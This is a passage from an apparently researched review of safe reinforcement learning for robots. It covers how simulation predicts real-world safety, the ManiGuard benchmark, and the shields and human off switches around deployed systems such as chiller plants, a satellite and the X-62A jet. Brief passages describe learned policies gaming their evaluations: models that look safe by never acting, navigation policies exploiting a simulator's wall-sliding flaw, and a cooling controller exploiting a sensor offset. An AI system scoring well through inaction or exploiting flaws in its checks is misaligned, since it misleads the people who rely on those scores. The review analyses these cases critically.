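During most of a run that ends in a crash, no crash is imminent. The study's computing-time figures imply that a typical run has about 90 moments. In the real runs that ended in collisions, 91.0% of moments passed the check, so a typical crash adds about eight failures and more than 80 passes. If every run ended in a crash like these, the safety rate would still be 91%.

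The overall rate also hides two opposite changes. In runs with collisions, the share of safe moments fell from 94.4% in simulation to 91.0% on the robot. In successful runs, it rose from 99.6% to 99.9%. Successful runs are much more common, so their small rise canceled out both the larger fall and the increase in collisions.

The check would miss many failures even if it counted runs instead of moments. It assumes the robot carries out each command exactly as the simple model predicts, so it ignores the delays that He and colleagues blame for the lower success rate. It also looks only as far as the next command, so it can pass a robot that is heading for a corner it can't get out of. He and colleagues say that only the range of speeds is formally guaranteed, and that the collision check is a sampled test. Between simulation and the Jackal, the range hardly changed for forward speed and widened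 by about 14% for turning speed. This suggests the policy didn't become much more sensitive to small sensor errors, and that the extra collisions came from larger errors or from what happened after the policy issued its commands.

A robot that stops whenever it is unsure will reach fewer goals without hitting anything, so its success rate can fall without it becoming less safe. On the Jackal, however, extra collisions accounted for three quarters of the drop in success. An operator should therefore treat the 8.0% as the safety result and the 99.2% as a description of how the policy behaves from moment to moment.

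### Drones and the controller underneath

There is much less evidence on quadrotors, drones with four rotors. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, a University of Toronto thesis that presents the suite safe-control-gym, uses transfer as one of its three measures of safety, alongside meeting constraints and robustness. Measuring transfer between versions of a simulated drone helps prepare for flight, but it can't reveal an effect that all the versions leave out.

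A newer analysis addresses one such effect. A learned policy often doesn't drive the motors itself. It chooses a direction or a tilt, and a conventional low-level controller makes the machine follow. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, studied a policy that trains on a simplified drone, which tilts to the commanded angle at once. A more complete drone takes time to tilt, and may swing past the angle. They prove that the probability of staying safe for a whole flight is at least

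1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α)

Here δ is the highest probability of a violation on the simplified drone. The controller starts with an average tilt error of e₀, and a share α of any error remains after each step. D is how much the policy changes its commands in total during the flight, β is how much of each change becomes new error, and L is how strongly a tilt error affects the probabilities of the drone's next position.

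Suppose δ is 0.025, L is 0.05, e₀ is zero, β is 1 and D is 2. If the controller removes half of its error at each step, the flight has at least a 77.5% chance of being safe. If it removes only a tenth, the last term reaches 1 and there is no guarantee. A policy that keeps changing its commands also weakens the guarantee, because D grows with every new command.

Rabiei and colleagues tested the idea only in simulation, on a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The drone's goal lay exactly on the edge of the forbidden area, so any overshoot was a violation. The researchers kept the policy fixed and varied how fast the low-level controller responded and how well it damped oscillations, testing each combination from 100 starting positions. Violations occurred only when the controller was both slow and poorly damped, though having none from 100 starting positions is still compatible with a violation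 rate of up to 3%.

The simulation supports the direction of the result more than it supports the formula. Rabiei and colleagues give flight equations with no random disturbances, so even a tiny error in tilt is certain to move the drone to a different position. This means no finite value of L works, and the formula guarantees nothing. The proof also requires an average of at most 0.025 unsafe steps per flight, but training used a looser limit, an average of about 0.025 per step.

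Replacing or retuning a low-level controller can make a policy unsafe even if the policy itself stays the same. Worn motors or a heavier payload may have the same effect, because they change how well the controller follows its commands. A safety test on one drone therefore applies to the policy and the controller together.

### How much weight the hardware results can bear

Five or ten trials per policy can reveal a large failure but can't show that failures are rare. A policy that completes ten trials without falling could still fall in up to 26% of trials, or 45% if it completes only five. If all five SPiDR policies on the Go1 completed ten trials each without falling, the pooled trials suggest that their average fall rate is probably below 6%. A 6% rate would be encouraging for a research robot but far too high for a machine that works near people all day.

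The hazards were also mild. The car could hit tires, the Jackal could hit cylinders in a laboratory, and the Go1 could overextend its legs. None of these hazards involved people. The race car also had advantages that few deployed robots have, because an external motion-capture system tracked its position and the obstacles never moved. Perception problems, which made the simulated benchmarks much harder, hardly arose. *SPiDR* includes one test with camera images, but it is a simulated task in which a policy balances a pole on a cart.

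In both studies, the team that invented the method also tested it. They chose the competing methods, the settings and the tasks, and for SPiDR they tuned the weight on the robots themselves, so small differences between methods would mean little. The failures of domain randomization are too large to dismiss this way, especially since lower cost limits didn't fix the problem on the car. The successes are easier to doubt, because a lab has less reason to write a paper when its new method breaks the robot. Published failures tend to be those of the method that the new one is meant to replace.

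The Jackal study is a partial exception. He and colleagues reported a clear rise in collisions for their method, although they describe the result in their abstract as "successful sim-to-real transfer". They give real-world rates only for that method, so the trials can't show whether the alternatives would have crashed more or less often.

*SPiDR* released the trained Go1 policies and the code for converting them to run on the robot, so an independent test would not be difficult. Another laboratory with a Go1 could run several hundred trials, on different floors and with a load on the robot's back, and count both the joint violations and the falls.

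## Does simulation predict which policy is safer, and by how much?

The Jackal trials covered only one method. Checking whether a simulator ranks policies correctly requires testing several policies both in simulation and on the same physical task. Researchers have made many such comparisons for task success and far fewer for safety. In the most detailed safety comparison, simulation predicted fairly well how often a robot would finish its task without breaking a rule, but not how often it would break one.

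### Measuring predictive value

Researchers build a simulated copy of a real scene and run the same policies in both, which gives each policy a simulated score s_i and a real score y_i. They usually summarize the agreement with the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(s_i − s̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(s_i − s̄)² · Σ(y_i − ȳ)²)

Here s̄ and ȳ are the averages over all policies. The correlation is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if the scores have no linear relationship.

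A high correlation requires only that simulated and real results lie close to an upward-sloping line, so simulated collision rates can still be far from the real ones. Suppose three policies collide in 1%, 2% and 3% of simulated runs and in 10%, 20% and 30% of real ones. The correlation is 1, and the simulation ranks the policies correctly. But a company that tolerates collisions in up to 5% of runs would approve all three based on the simulation, even though they all exceed that limit in real runs.

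Two other measures separate ranking from level. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how serious the ranking mistakes are:

MMRV = (1/n) Σ_i max_j |y_i − y_j| · 1[the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order]

For each of the n policies, it takes the largest real difference between that policy and any policy that simulation ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences. It is zero in the example. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of simulated surgical robots, also uses the mean bias error, which is the average simulated score minus the average real one. In the example this is −18 percentage points, and of the three measures, the company would get a warning only from this one.

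### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, introduced this use of correlation for indoor navigation. They wanted to know whether the results of a 2019 contest, run entirely in the Habitat simulator, would hold on a robot. They scanned a laboratory room containing cardboard obstacles to make a simulated replica. They trained nine policies by reinforcement learning in other simulated buildings and tested each one on the same goals in the room and the replica. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours.

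With the contest's settings, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the policies reached the goal in almost every simulated run, while their real success rates varied widely. A second score, which also rewards short paths, had a correlation of 0.60, but the simulator ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

Much of the problem came from one flaw in how Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated robot hit a wall, Habitat let it slide along the surface and measured its path as a straight line, even if that line went through the wall. The policies had learned to use this to cut corners. The real robot had bump sensors that made it stop at every contact.

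Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of sliding and motor noise and kept the one with the highest correlation, which had neither. The correlation rose to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for the path score, and the number of misordered pairs fell to five. In their published path scores, which run from 0 to 1, the average gap between simulation and reality also fell, from 0.14 to 0.05. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the settings and measured the results with the same nine policies in the same room.

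### Recent simulators and task success

Most recent comparisons use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements for a robot arm. These models learn mainly by imitating demonstrations, and researchers mostly score them on whether they complete a task.

Simulated and real results can correlate very strongly on simple tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, based on results from 752 real tasks, but is less certain about opening and closing things. *X2Real* (2026) also reports 0.96 for general manipulation, but 0.74 across all its tasks. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found that the correlation improved when its simulations closely matched the conditions of the real tests.

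How well simulation predicts real rankings also depends on the simulator. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with a real robot arm, using five policies and nine tasks. The average correlations between simulated and real rankings were 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70. These numbers are rough, since a random ordering of five policies would give a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time. *H2RBench* (2026) pools its results across tasks for this reason, but if some tasks are harder than others in both simulation and reality, the pooled correlation can be high even when the simulated results don't show which policy is better.

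Simulated success rates can be too high, too low or about right, so an operator can't apply a standard correction to them. In *WorldComposer* (2026), simulated and real success rates were nearly equal. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), scores were slightly higher in simulation. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a video-generating model as the simulator. It ranked eight policies accurately but predicted success rates that were too low.

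High correlations for task success don't show that a simulator predicts harm. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) points out that most simulators don't model damage, so a robot that completes its task by crushing something still gets a full score. In self-driving research, *Sim2Val* (2025) reports high correlations between real and simulated driving for safety-related measures such as the distance to the nearest road user. However, each simulation started by replaying two seconds of a real drive and then ran for only eight more, which left little time for errors to build up.

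### Task success and safety in ManiGuard

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored safety separately from success on 200 simulated household tasks in six families. In Clutter, for example, a robot arm removes an object from among crowded tableware, and in Cabinet it puts an object in a drawer. Each task has a written safety rule, such as keeping a jar on the table until its lid is closed. A program checks the rule at every time step using the simulator's exact state. In Clutter and Cabinet, an object counts as toppled once it tilts beyond a threshold, usually 45 degrees. The program never intervenes, so a policy can complete a task while breaking its safety rule, or fail the task without breaking the rule.

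Peng and colleagues tested three models as released, then fine-tuned those and a fourth on 40 safe demonstrations per task. After fine-tuning, 6% to 21% of each model's successful attempts still broke a rule. The models π0 and π0.5 each completed about 32% of attempts, but π0 broke a rule in 24% of its attempts and π0.5 in 18%.

### Apparent safety through inaction

As released, the three models looked safe, following the rules in 78% to 83% of attempts, but they completed the task in fewer than 2%. In between half and four-fifths of their safe attempts, the arm never touched a task object.

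Peng and colleagues correct for this with the engaged violation rate. An attempt counts as engaged once any part of the arm touches an object that matters to the task, and the engaged violation rate is the share of those attempts that break a rule. Since they don't count violations before the first touch,

violation rate = share of attempts engaged × engaged violation rate

For π0.5 as released, this is 41.3% × 54.0% = 22.3%. The table covers the three models tested both before and after fine-tuning. Its last column leaves out Clutter, where no policy broke a rule in simulation.

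| Model | Engaged | Violation rate | Engaged violation rate | Same, without Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, as released | 41% | 22% | 54% | 61% |
| π0.5, fine-tuned | 84% | 18% | 21% | 29% |
| π0, as released | 56% | 17% | 30% | 51% |
| π0, fine-tuned | 96% | 24% | 25% | 35% |
| SmolVLA, as released | 33% | 17% | 51% | 61% |
| SmolVLA, fine-tuned | 89% | 37% | 42% | 58% |

Fine-tuning raised the ordinary violation rate of π0 and SmolVLA because both policies touched things much more often. Their engaged rate, which measures how often they broke a rule once they touched something, fell. Operators can use the ordinary rate to estimate how many accidents to expect from a policy as it is. The engaged rate gives them a better idea of what would happen if the policy became more active.

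The engaged rate also has weaknesses. A policy that brushes against a cup and then freezes counts as engaged and safe. The rate also depends on which tasks a policy engages with. As released, π0 looks much safer than π0.5, at 30% against 54%. Much of that gap comes from Clutter, where π0 touched something in 143 of 165 attempts and π0.5 did so in 30. Without Clutter, the gap shrinks from 24 points to 10.

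The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) recommends reporting safety and task performance together, so that an overcautious model doesn't score well just by refusing often. Safe reinforcement learning has the same problem. For example, PPO-Lagrangian met its cost limit on several navigation tasks but earned almost no reward.

### Twelve comparisons with a real arm

Peng and colleagues then tested three fine-tuned models on a physical Franka arm, in one Clutter scene and one Cabinet scene that mirrored simulated ones. The Cabinet task was shortened to end once the drawer was open and its path was clear. Each model made 30 attempts in the familiar scene and 30 in a changed one. In the changed scene, half the attempts used a different-looking target and half had the objects moved. The simulated tests followed the same plan. The table gives counts out of 30 attempts.

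| Scene | Model | Safe successes: simulated, real | Violations: simulated, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, familiar | π0.5 | 24, 26 | 0, 0 |
| | π0 | 23, 20 | 0, 0 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 10, 2 | 0, 4 |
| Clutter, changed | π0.5 | 18, 13 | 0, 17 |
| | π0 | 15, 8 | 0, 20 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 8, 0 | 0, 16 |
| Cabinet, familiar | π0.5 | 12, 16 | 6, 4 |
| | π0 | 8, 8 | 9, 4 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 1, 1 | 12, 21 |
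| Cabinet, changed | π0.5 | 7, 5 | 4, 19 |
| | π0 | 1, 2 | 6, 14 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 0, 1 | 9, 4 |

Across the 12 rows, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for task success, 0.88 for safe success and 0.09 for the violation rate. Differences in scene difficulty don't explain the two high correlations, which rise slightly, to 0.92 and 0.96, when each model is compared only with the others in the same scene. The correlation for violations remains low in that comparison, at 0.13.

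In the familiar scenes, the simulated violation rate was close to the rate on the real arm, at 15% against 18%. The simulation predicted that violations would fall slightly in the changed scenes, to 11%, but on the real arm they nearly tripled, to 50%.

### Is the low correlation real?

Several weaknesses of the experiment could have lowered the correlation for violations. Half of the simulated rates are zero, so there is no variation among them to correlate with the real rates. But the correlation is only 0.02 even when Clutter is left out and just the six Cabinet rows are counted. The zeros are also inaccurate, since the real arm broke the rule in 53 of 90 attempts in the changed Clutter scene, while the seven model versions in the main simulated tests never broke it in 5,775 Clutter attempts.

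With 30 attempts, a measured rate of 50% is uncertain by about 18 points either way. The real rates differ by much more than that, so correcting for sampling noise raises the correlation only from 0.09 to about 0.10. Having only 12 rows is a bigger problem, because even if they were independent, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. The 0.09 also combines a correlation of 0.79 in the familiar scenes with one of −0.80 in the changed scenes. Each of those comes from only six rows, so neither is precise.

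The real scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, and the physical changes may have been harder to handle. But in the changed scenes, the models completed 33% of attempts on the real arm and 28% in simulation, so the real task was no harder to finish.

The robot's operator, not the monitoring program, judged the real attempts. An overly strict operator would probably have counted too many violations in the familiar scenes as well, but the totals there nearly agreed. The operator could still have judged the changed scenes differently from the program, and rescoring the videos with a measured tilt angle would help settle this.

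A more likely explanation is that simulators predict where things end up better than they predict forces. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, found that simulation of a car spinning 180 degrees while reversing matched the real car's change of heading, sideways slip and speed-adjusted turning rate, but not its forces or roll. An arm's success at its task depends largely on where the object ends up, while a brief push may determine whether a neighboring glass falls over.

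The exact correlation is therefore too uncertain to rely on, but the error in the simulated violation rate is too large to be due to chance. For these two tasks, that rate predicted safety poorly once the scene changed.

### Which policy is safer?

Peng and colleagues conclude that simulation "predicts which policy is safer, but not how unsafe it is". That is true of safe success, on which π0.5 ranked first, π0 second and GR00T third in all four scenes, both in simulation and on the real arm. But because the order was the same every time, this is weaker evidence than four correct predictions would suggest. Someone who guessed a single order for all four scenes would have had a one-in-six chance of being right in all of them.

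Safe success also depends on skill, so a clumsy but harmless policy ranks low. Simulation was much worse at predicting how the models rank by violation rate alone. It put them in a definite order only in the two Cabinet scenes, and only two of those six pairwise orderings held on the real arm. In the changed Cabinet scene, the order was exactly reversed. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) there is 0.44, compared with zero for safe success in every scene.

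Inaction may explain part of the reversal. GR00T had the fewest real violations in that scene, with 4, but it completed the task only 3 times in 30. If it often failed to touch anything, it would look safe for the same reason as the released models. The published counts for the real arm don't include engagement, so they aren't enough to test this explanation.

### Do policies fail in the same way?

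Some failures seen in simulation also occur in reality. In both, GR00T sometimes opened the drawer only after knocking over the object in its path. Choromanski and colleagues searched for unsafe behavior with their video model by adding hazards to images of real scenes. When asked to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and when asked to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. Both failures happened again when the team recreated the scenes with real props. The team reports examples but no rate, so it is unclear how many predicted failures would be false alarms.

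Other failures, such as the one in the changed Clutter scene, don't appear in simulation at all. A policy can also succeed in both simulation and reality but behave differently. In *X2Real*, a policy used different ways to put a spoon in a bowl, succeeding in 80% of simulated attempts and 100% of real ones. Simulators can also mislead about which changes are dangerous. In *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, unfamiliar objects reduced real performance the most, followed by new layouts, but only one of the three simulators reproduced that order.

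An engineer can therefore use simulated failures as a list of things to check on the real machine, but not seeing a failure in simulation is weak evidence that it won't happen on the machine.

### What this implies for safe reinforcement learning

The models in ManiGuard learned from demonstrations, without trial and error or a cost limit. The results are still relevant to safe reinforcement learning because a simulator in which a glass never topples will miss that hazard however the policy learned. But they can't show how large the simulation error would be for a policy trained under a constraint, or whether one constrained method would still rank above another in the real world.

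Constrained policies may do worse because reinforcement learning can exploit a simulator's flaws, as it did with the wall-sliding robots, while imitation gives a policy much less opportunity to do so. But many safe reinforcement learning tasks define harm by position, such as entering a marked zone, which should be easier to simulate than a collision between two glasses.

The closest evidence on ranking comes from *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), which moved driving policies trained by reinforcement learning from a simulator to a full-size vehicle. It reports that the method with the best safety results kept its advantage while absolute performance got worse. In an intermediate simulated test with rougher camera-based perception, even that method completed only 8 of 30 drives.

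Constrained methods are also hard to compare statistically because their simulated costs cluster around the shared limit, much like the near-perfect success rates in the Habitat contest. Simulated cost then can't predict which policy will be safer, even if the policies differ greatly in reality. The race car is a small-scale example, since both training methods met the limit in simulation but only one met it on the track.

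## Which deployed systems use reinforcement learning, and what keeps them safe?

Although simulators predict violations poorly, reinforcement learning has controlled chillers, a satellite, fusion plasmas and a fighter jet. To keep these machines safe, engineers restricted what the policy could command, kept a simpler controller or a harmless idle state in reserve, and usually gave a person an off switch. They did not rely on the policy having few violations in simulation. Training also contributed to safety in several cases, though it is often hard to tell how much.

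### Cooling two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account. DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane ran live experiments at a university campus and at a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At each site, a program controlled the chiller plant, which cools the water used to cool the air. Every five minutes, the program chose 12 settings, such as the temperature of the water leaving each chiller, to try to reduce energy use.

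The team had no accurate simulator of either plant, so the program learned from the plant's own records and retrained every day. It was therefore exploring on real equipment, which is the situation OpenAI had in mind when it built Safety Gym. But instead of training a policy network against a cost limit, the team had the program search through possible actions and check each one. A single decision went like this:

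1. Fixed rules chose how many chillers to run. A chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours, and the learned model looked only 15 minutes ahead.
2. The program generated up to 100,000 combinations of the other settings. All of them satisfied 59 limits on actions.
3. Ten neural networks, which differed in their random starting values and the order of their training data, predicted the energy use of each combination. They also predicted the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained sensor readings would reach.
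4. The program discarded every combination that might break a sensor limit. With an upper limit u, it kept a combination only if μ + ασ ≤ u, where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation and α is 1.
5. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement among the networks. In 5% of decisions it explored by picking at random, favoring combinations that looked efficient but uncertain.
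6. The building's own control system ran its safety checks and could change the settings before passing them to the equipment.

Suppose the water has to stay at or below 45°F and the average prediction for some combination is 44.5°F. The program adds the standard deviation to that average. If the standard deviation is 0.3°F, the sum is 44.8°F and the combination passes. If it is 0.8°F, the sum is 45.3°F and the program discards the combination. When exploring, the program can only pick from combinations that have passed this test.

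The plant went back to its usual rule-based controller if no combination passed or if a reading broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount. Either company could also switch the program off by hand, and an operator then had to flip a switch to let it resume.

Each experiment lasted three months, with the program and the rule-based controller in charge on alternate days. The program therefore made about 13,000 decisions per site. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The program used 9% less energy than the rule-based controller at the campus and 13% less at the mixed-use complex.

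The safety result is less precise. The program kept sensor readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. Both sometimes violated the limits, in some cases because the team had set them too tight. Still, a building manager would learn more from this comparison with the controller already in use than from an average cost below 25.

### Where the checks could fail

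The margin in step 4 is thin. Even if prediction errors were normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a combination that barely passed would have a 16% chance of breaking the limit. The program also tends to choose such combinations whenever cooling less saves energy.

Like SPiDR's simulators, the ten networks can agree and all be wrong. Early in the project, the networks made little use of the settings they were supposed to evaluate. The old controller had rarely varied many of these settings, so the records contained little information about the effects of changing them. The networks could still predict the recorded data well from the weather and the building's condition. But a network that doesn't use the settings makes the same prediction for every combination, so step 4 can't separate safe combinations from unsafe ones.

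Luo and colleagues found the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the model's predicted effect with what engineers expected. For example, running two chillers when demand is low should use more energy than running one. They collected a few dozen such relationships and used a new model's average score on them to decide whether to deploy it. They also got better models by training only on data from the program's own decisions, even though the old controller had produced about ten times as much data.

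The checks also depend on accurate sensors. In one case, a chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the thermometer on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The program learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the reading in the main pipe to exactly 45°F. This saved energy, but if the main pipe's thermometer read too low, the water was over the limit and none of the six steps would have revealed it.

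### Google's data centers

The team based its algorithm on one that Google had used to cool its data centers. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how that system moved from recommending settings to operators to applying them itself. The system also worked in five-minute steps, discarded actions with uncertain effects and checked the rest against limits that operators had set. The data center's local controller then checked the instructions against its own limits, so a faulty instruction from the remote software would reach the equipment only if it also passed the local check.

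Operators of Google's cooling system could turn off AI control at any time, and control then passed gradually to the ordinary rules to avoid a sudden change in cooling. Google also limited the AI to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, giving up some energy savings.

Gamble and Gao report that efficiency gains grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. These figures compare the system with past performance, which is weaker evidence than alternating days with the system on and off. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the system broke its limits or how often operators took over.

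It is also debatable whether this system used reinforcement learning, a term the 2018 announcement never uses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case because the system may have used predictive control, in which a program forecasts the results of possible actions and picks the best. However, Luo and colleagues describe their own algorithm as reinforcement learning and as similar to Google's. The same limits and fallback would work with either kind of program, so the distinction matters little for safety.

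### A satellite with a speed limit

*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports the first test in orbit of an AI controller that turns a satellite. The University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin launched the 4.2-kilogram satellite, InnoCube, in January 2025. It turns by spinning three internal wheels. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the satellite rotates in the other.

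The policy was trained entirely in simulation, using a variant of PPO, the unconstrained baseline in many benchmark comparisons. Its last training stage alone ran for a billion steps, which would have taken 32 years on the satellite at one step per second.

A separate program called the Safety Cage capped two wheels at 1,500 revolutions per minute and the third at 700, and limited how quickly they could speed up. The simulation had originally allowed 16,400 revolutions per minute. If the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second around any axis, a monitor switched the controller off, because fast rotation could bend the antennas or interrupt communication. The satellite would then drift harmlessly, since its solar panels produced enough power even while it tumbled. An operator on the ground had to reset the system before the next experiment.

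The wheel caps restrict how fast the satellite can spin, whatever the policy does. With the wheel and satellite properties used in the simulation, a satellite starting at rest can reach at most about 12 degrees per second around two of its axes, which is under the limit. It can reach about 24 degrees per second around the third axis, so the monitor was still necessary.

The team tightened the safety limits after launch, so the first policy to fly, on October 30, 2025, had never trained with them. It brought the satellite to within one degree of its target on all axes in 114 seconds. But on a larger turn it might have exceeded 20 degrees per second and been shut down. Djebko and colleagues therefore trained it further with this penalty for each axis:

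5 × max(0, |ω| − 10)²

where ω is the rotation rate in degrees per second. A rate of 12 adds a penalty of 20, and a rate of 20 adds 500.

This is a fixed penalty of the kind that constrained methods are meant to replace. Such penalties usually lead to an unpredictable number of violations, but that mattered less here because the cage would stop the controller after a violation. The penalty made the policy more useful by keeping it away from the shutdown limit.

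In December, the new policy completed seven turns in a row and settled within one degree each time, after 44 to 96 seconds. It did so even though the real wheels, unlike the simulated ones, took up to 20 seconds to respond after being switched on and sometimes did not respond to commands at low speeds. The satellite's conventional controller reached the same precision in only three of seven turns, but its designers had never tuned it for that precision.

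Unsupervised experiments could last at most 15 minutes, so these results show that the policy tolerated some simulation errors for short periods, but not how it would perform over months of wear.

### Fusion plasmas and balloons

A tokamak is an experimental fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to hold a ring of hot plasma in place. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2022), Jonas Degrave and colleagues trained a policy in a simulator and ran it on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. A conventional controller formed the plasma, then handed control to the policy, which read the magnetic sensors and commanded the coils directly. The experiments lasted only seconds.

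More of the safety came from training in this case. Simulated episodes ended early, with a penalty, when the plasma crossed certain limits or entered conditions that the simulator was known to model poorly. A person could not have stepped in during an experiment, because instabilities can grow within milliseconds, as *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) points out.

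The method was at first less precise than conventional control. Tracey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, reduced its errors and training time, and their new experiments on TCV agreed with their simulations. Researchers have since adapted the approach to other machines, including the EXL-50U (*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, 2026). This work is still experimental. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026), which tests a related controller on TCV without reinforcement learning, lists routine operation as a future goal.

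In 2020, Marc Bellemare and colleagues published a longer test on high-altitude balloons that Loon, a sister company of Google, used to provide internet access. A policy trained in simulation moved each balloon up or down to find winds that would keep it near a chosen place. In a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific Ocean, the policy did better than Loon's previous controller. The Balloon Learning Environment, a simulator that Google researchers later released, includes safety layers that can override the policy, for example when a balloon is too low or short of power.

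### The X-62A fighter jet

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified so experimental software can fly it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used it to test AI in dogfights (close-range fights between aircraft). A safety pilot was on board for the first AI flights. According to DARPA (2023), the team had no major problems but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

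Later in 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the teams began with defensive maneuvers and eventually let the aircraft come within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. They changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The safety pilots could disconnect the AI but never had to during the dogfights. DARPA also said the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight, according to Breaking Defense (2024).

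The official account mentions only machine learning. But Shield AI, one of the developers, says in *Autonomy for the World* that it used reinforcement learning "where appropriate" and tested the software in stages before flight.

Nobody used the switch, but that is only limited evidence that the system is safe. Even if all 21 flights had included a dogfight, the record would be compatible with a pilot having to take over in up to 13% of flights. The flights also didn't all test the same policy, because the software changed so much between them.

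The Air Force has also tested automatic protection on this aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe Guardrails, a kind of shield that blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup maneuver, usually a level U-turn. The program repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began this turn immediately, and calculates the smallest margin along the way:

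m(x) = min h(x_θ) for 0 ≤ θ ≤ T

Here x is the aircraft's present state, x_θ is its predicted state θ seconds into the turn, h is the margin to the nearest limit, and T is how far ahead the program looks. The turn also has to be complete by time T. The aircraft then receives

(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

where λ is near 0 when the margin is large and rises toward 1 as it shrinks. A pilot far from any limit has full control, and one who flies at a boundary gradually loses the ability to cross it.

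In September 2024, a human pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive below a floor of 18,700 feet, and Guardrails prevented both. Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 test scenarios. However, when the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the measured g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g, because the aircraft doesn't follow commands exactly. Fourteen successes are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%.

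A pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits tests the shield harder, in some ways, than a policy that has learned to fly safely. But the pilot understands why the controls have stopped responding, and a learned policy may react badly if it has never trained with the shield. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a similar shield with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only on a simulated X-62A.

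Flights have continued since then, though their organizers don't say whether the AI was trained with reinforcement learning. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes a missile-evasion system that was trained in billions of simulated missions and then completed over 100 test points in the air. Two people were on board during one of these flights, according to Aerospace America. The team also tested software that compares the AI's behavior in flight with its behavior in simulation, which could warn a crew before any limit is exceeded.

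In April 2026, the aircraft used an infrared sensor to intercept live targets 27 times over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel project that tested improved safety rules to stop autonomous aircraft from crossing limits set by the user. Engineers were still strengthening the safeguards around the policy after more than three years of AI flights.

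### How much of the safety came from training?

The table compares the four systems with the clearest safety arrangements.

| System | Where the policy learned | What enforced the limits | Who could take over | Reported operation | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | On the plants | Action limits, learned predictions, building controls | Both companies | Alternate days for 3 months per site | 9% and 13% less energy |
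| Google data centers | On data from the plants | Confidence checks, two sets of limits | Data center operators | About 9 months by mid-2018 | About 30% better efficiency |
| InnoCube satellite | In simulation | Wheel caps, automatic shutdown | Ground operators | Runs of up to 15 minutes | Within 1° in all 7 turns |
| X-62A dogfights | In simulation, at least in part | Fail-safes, safety pilots | Safety pilots | 21 test flights | No pilot takeover in dogfights |

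None of these accounts attributes safety to a constrained method from the benchmarks, such as a Lagrangian method or CPO. Luo and colleagues took another route because they found it very hard to get building managers to quantify how bad a violation would be, and because they thought it would be difficult to train a policy network that satisfied so many constraints at once. A Lagrangian method would have removed the first difficulty by adjusting the penalty automatically, but not the second.

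The designs therefore support the view that safety came mainly from the engineering around the policy, but they don't prove it, because nobody ran the same policies without that protection. Luo and colleagues say they couldn't measure how much each precaution helped, since their experiments were too short and conditions varied too much. If a policy rarely approached a limit, its shield may have had little effect.

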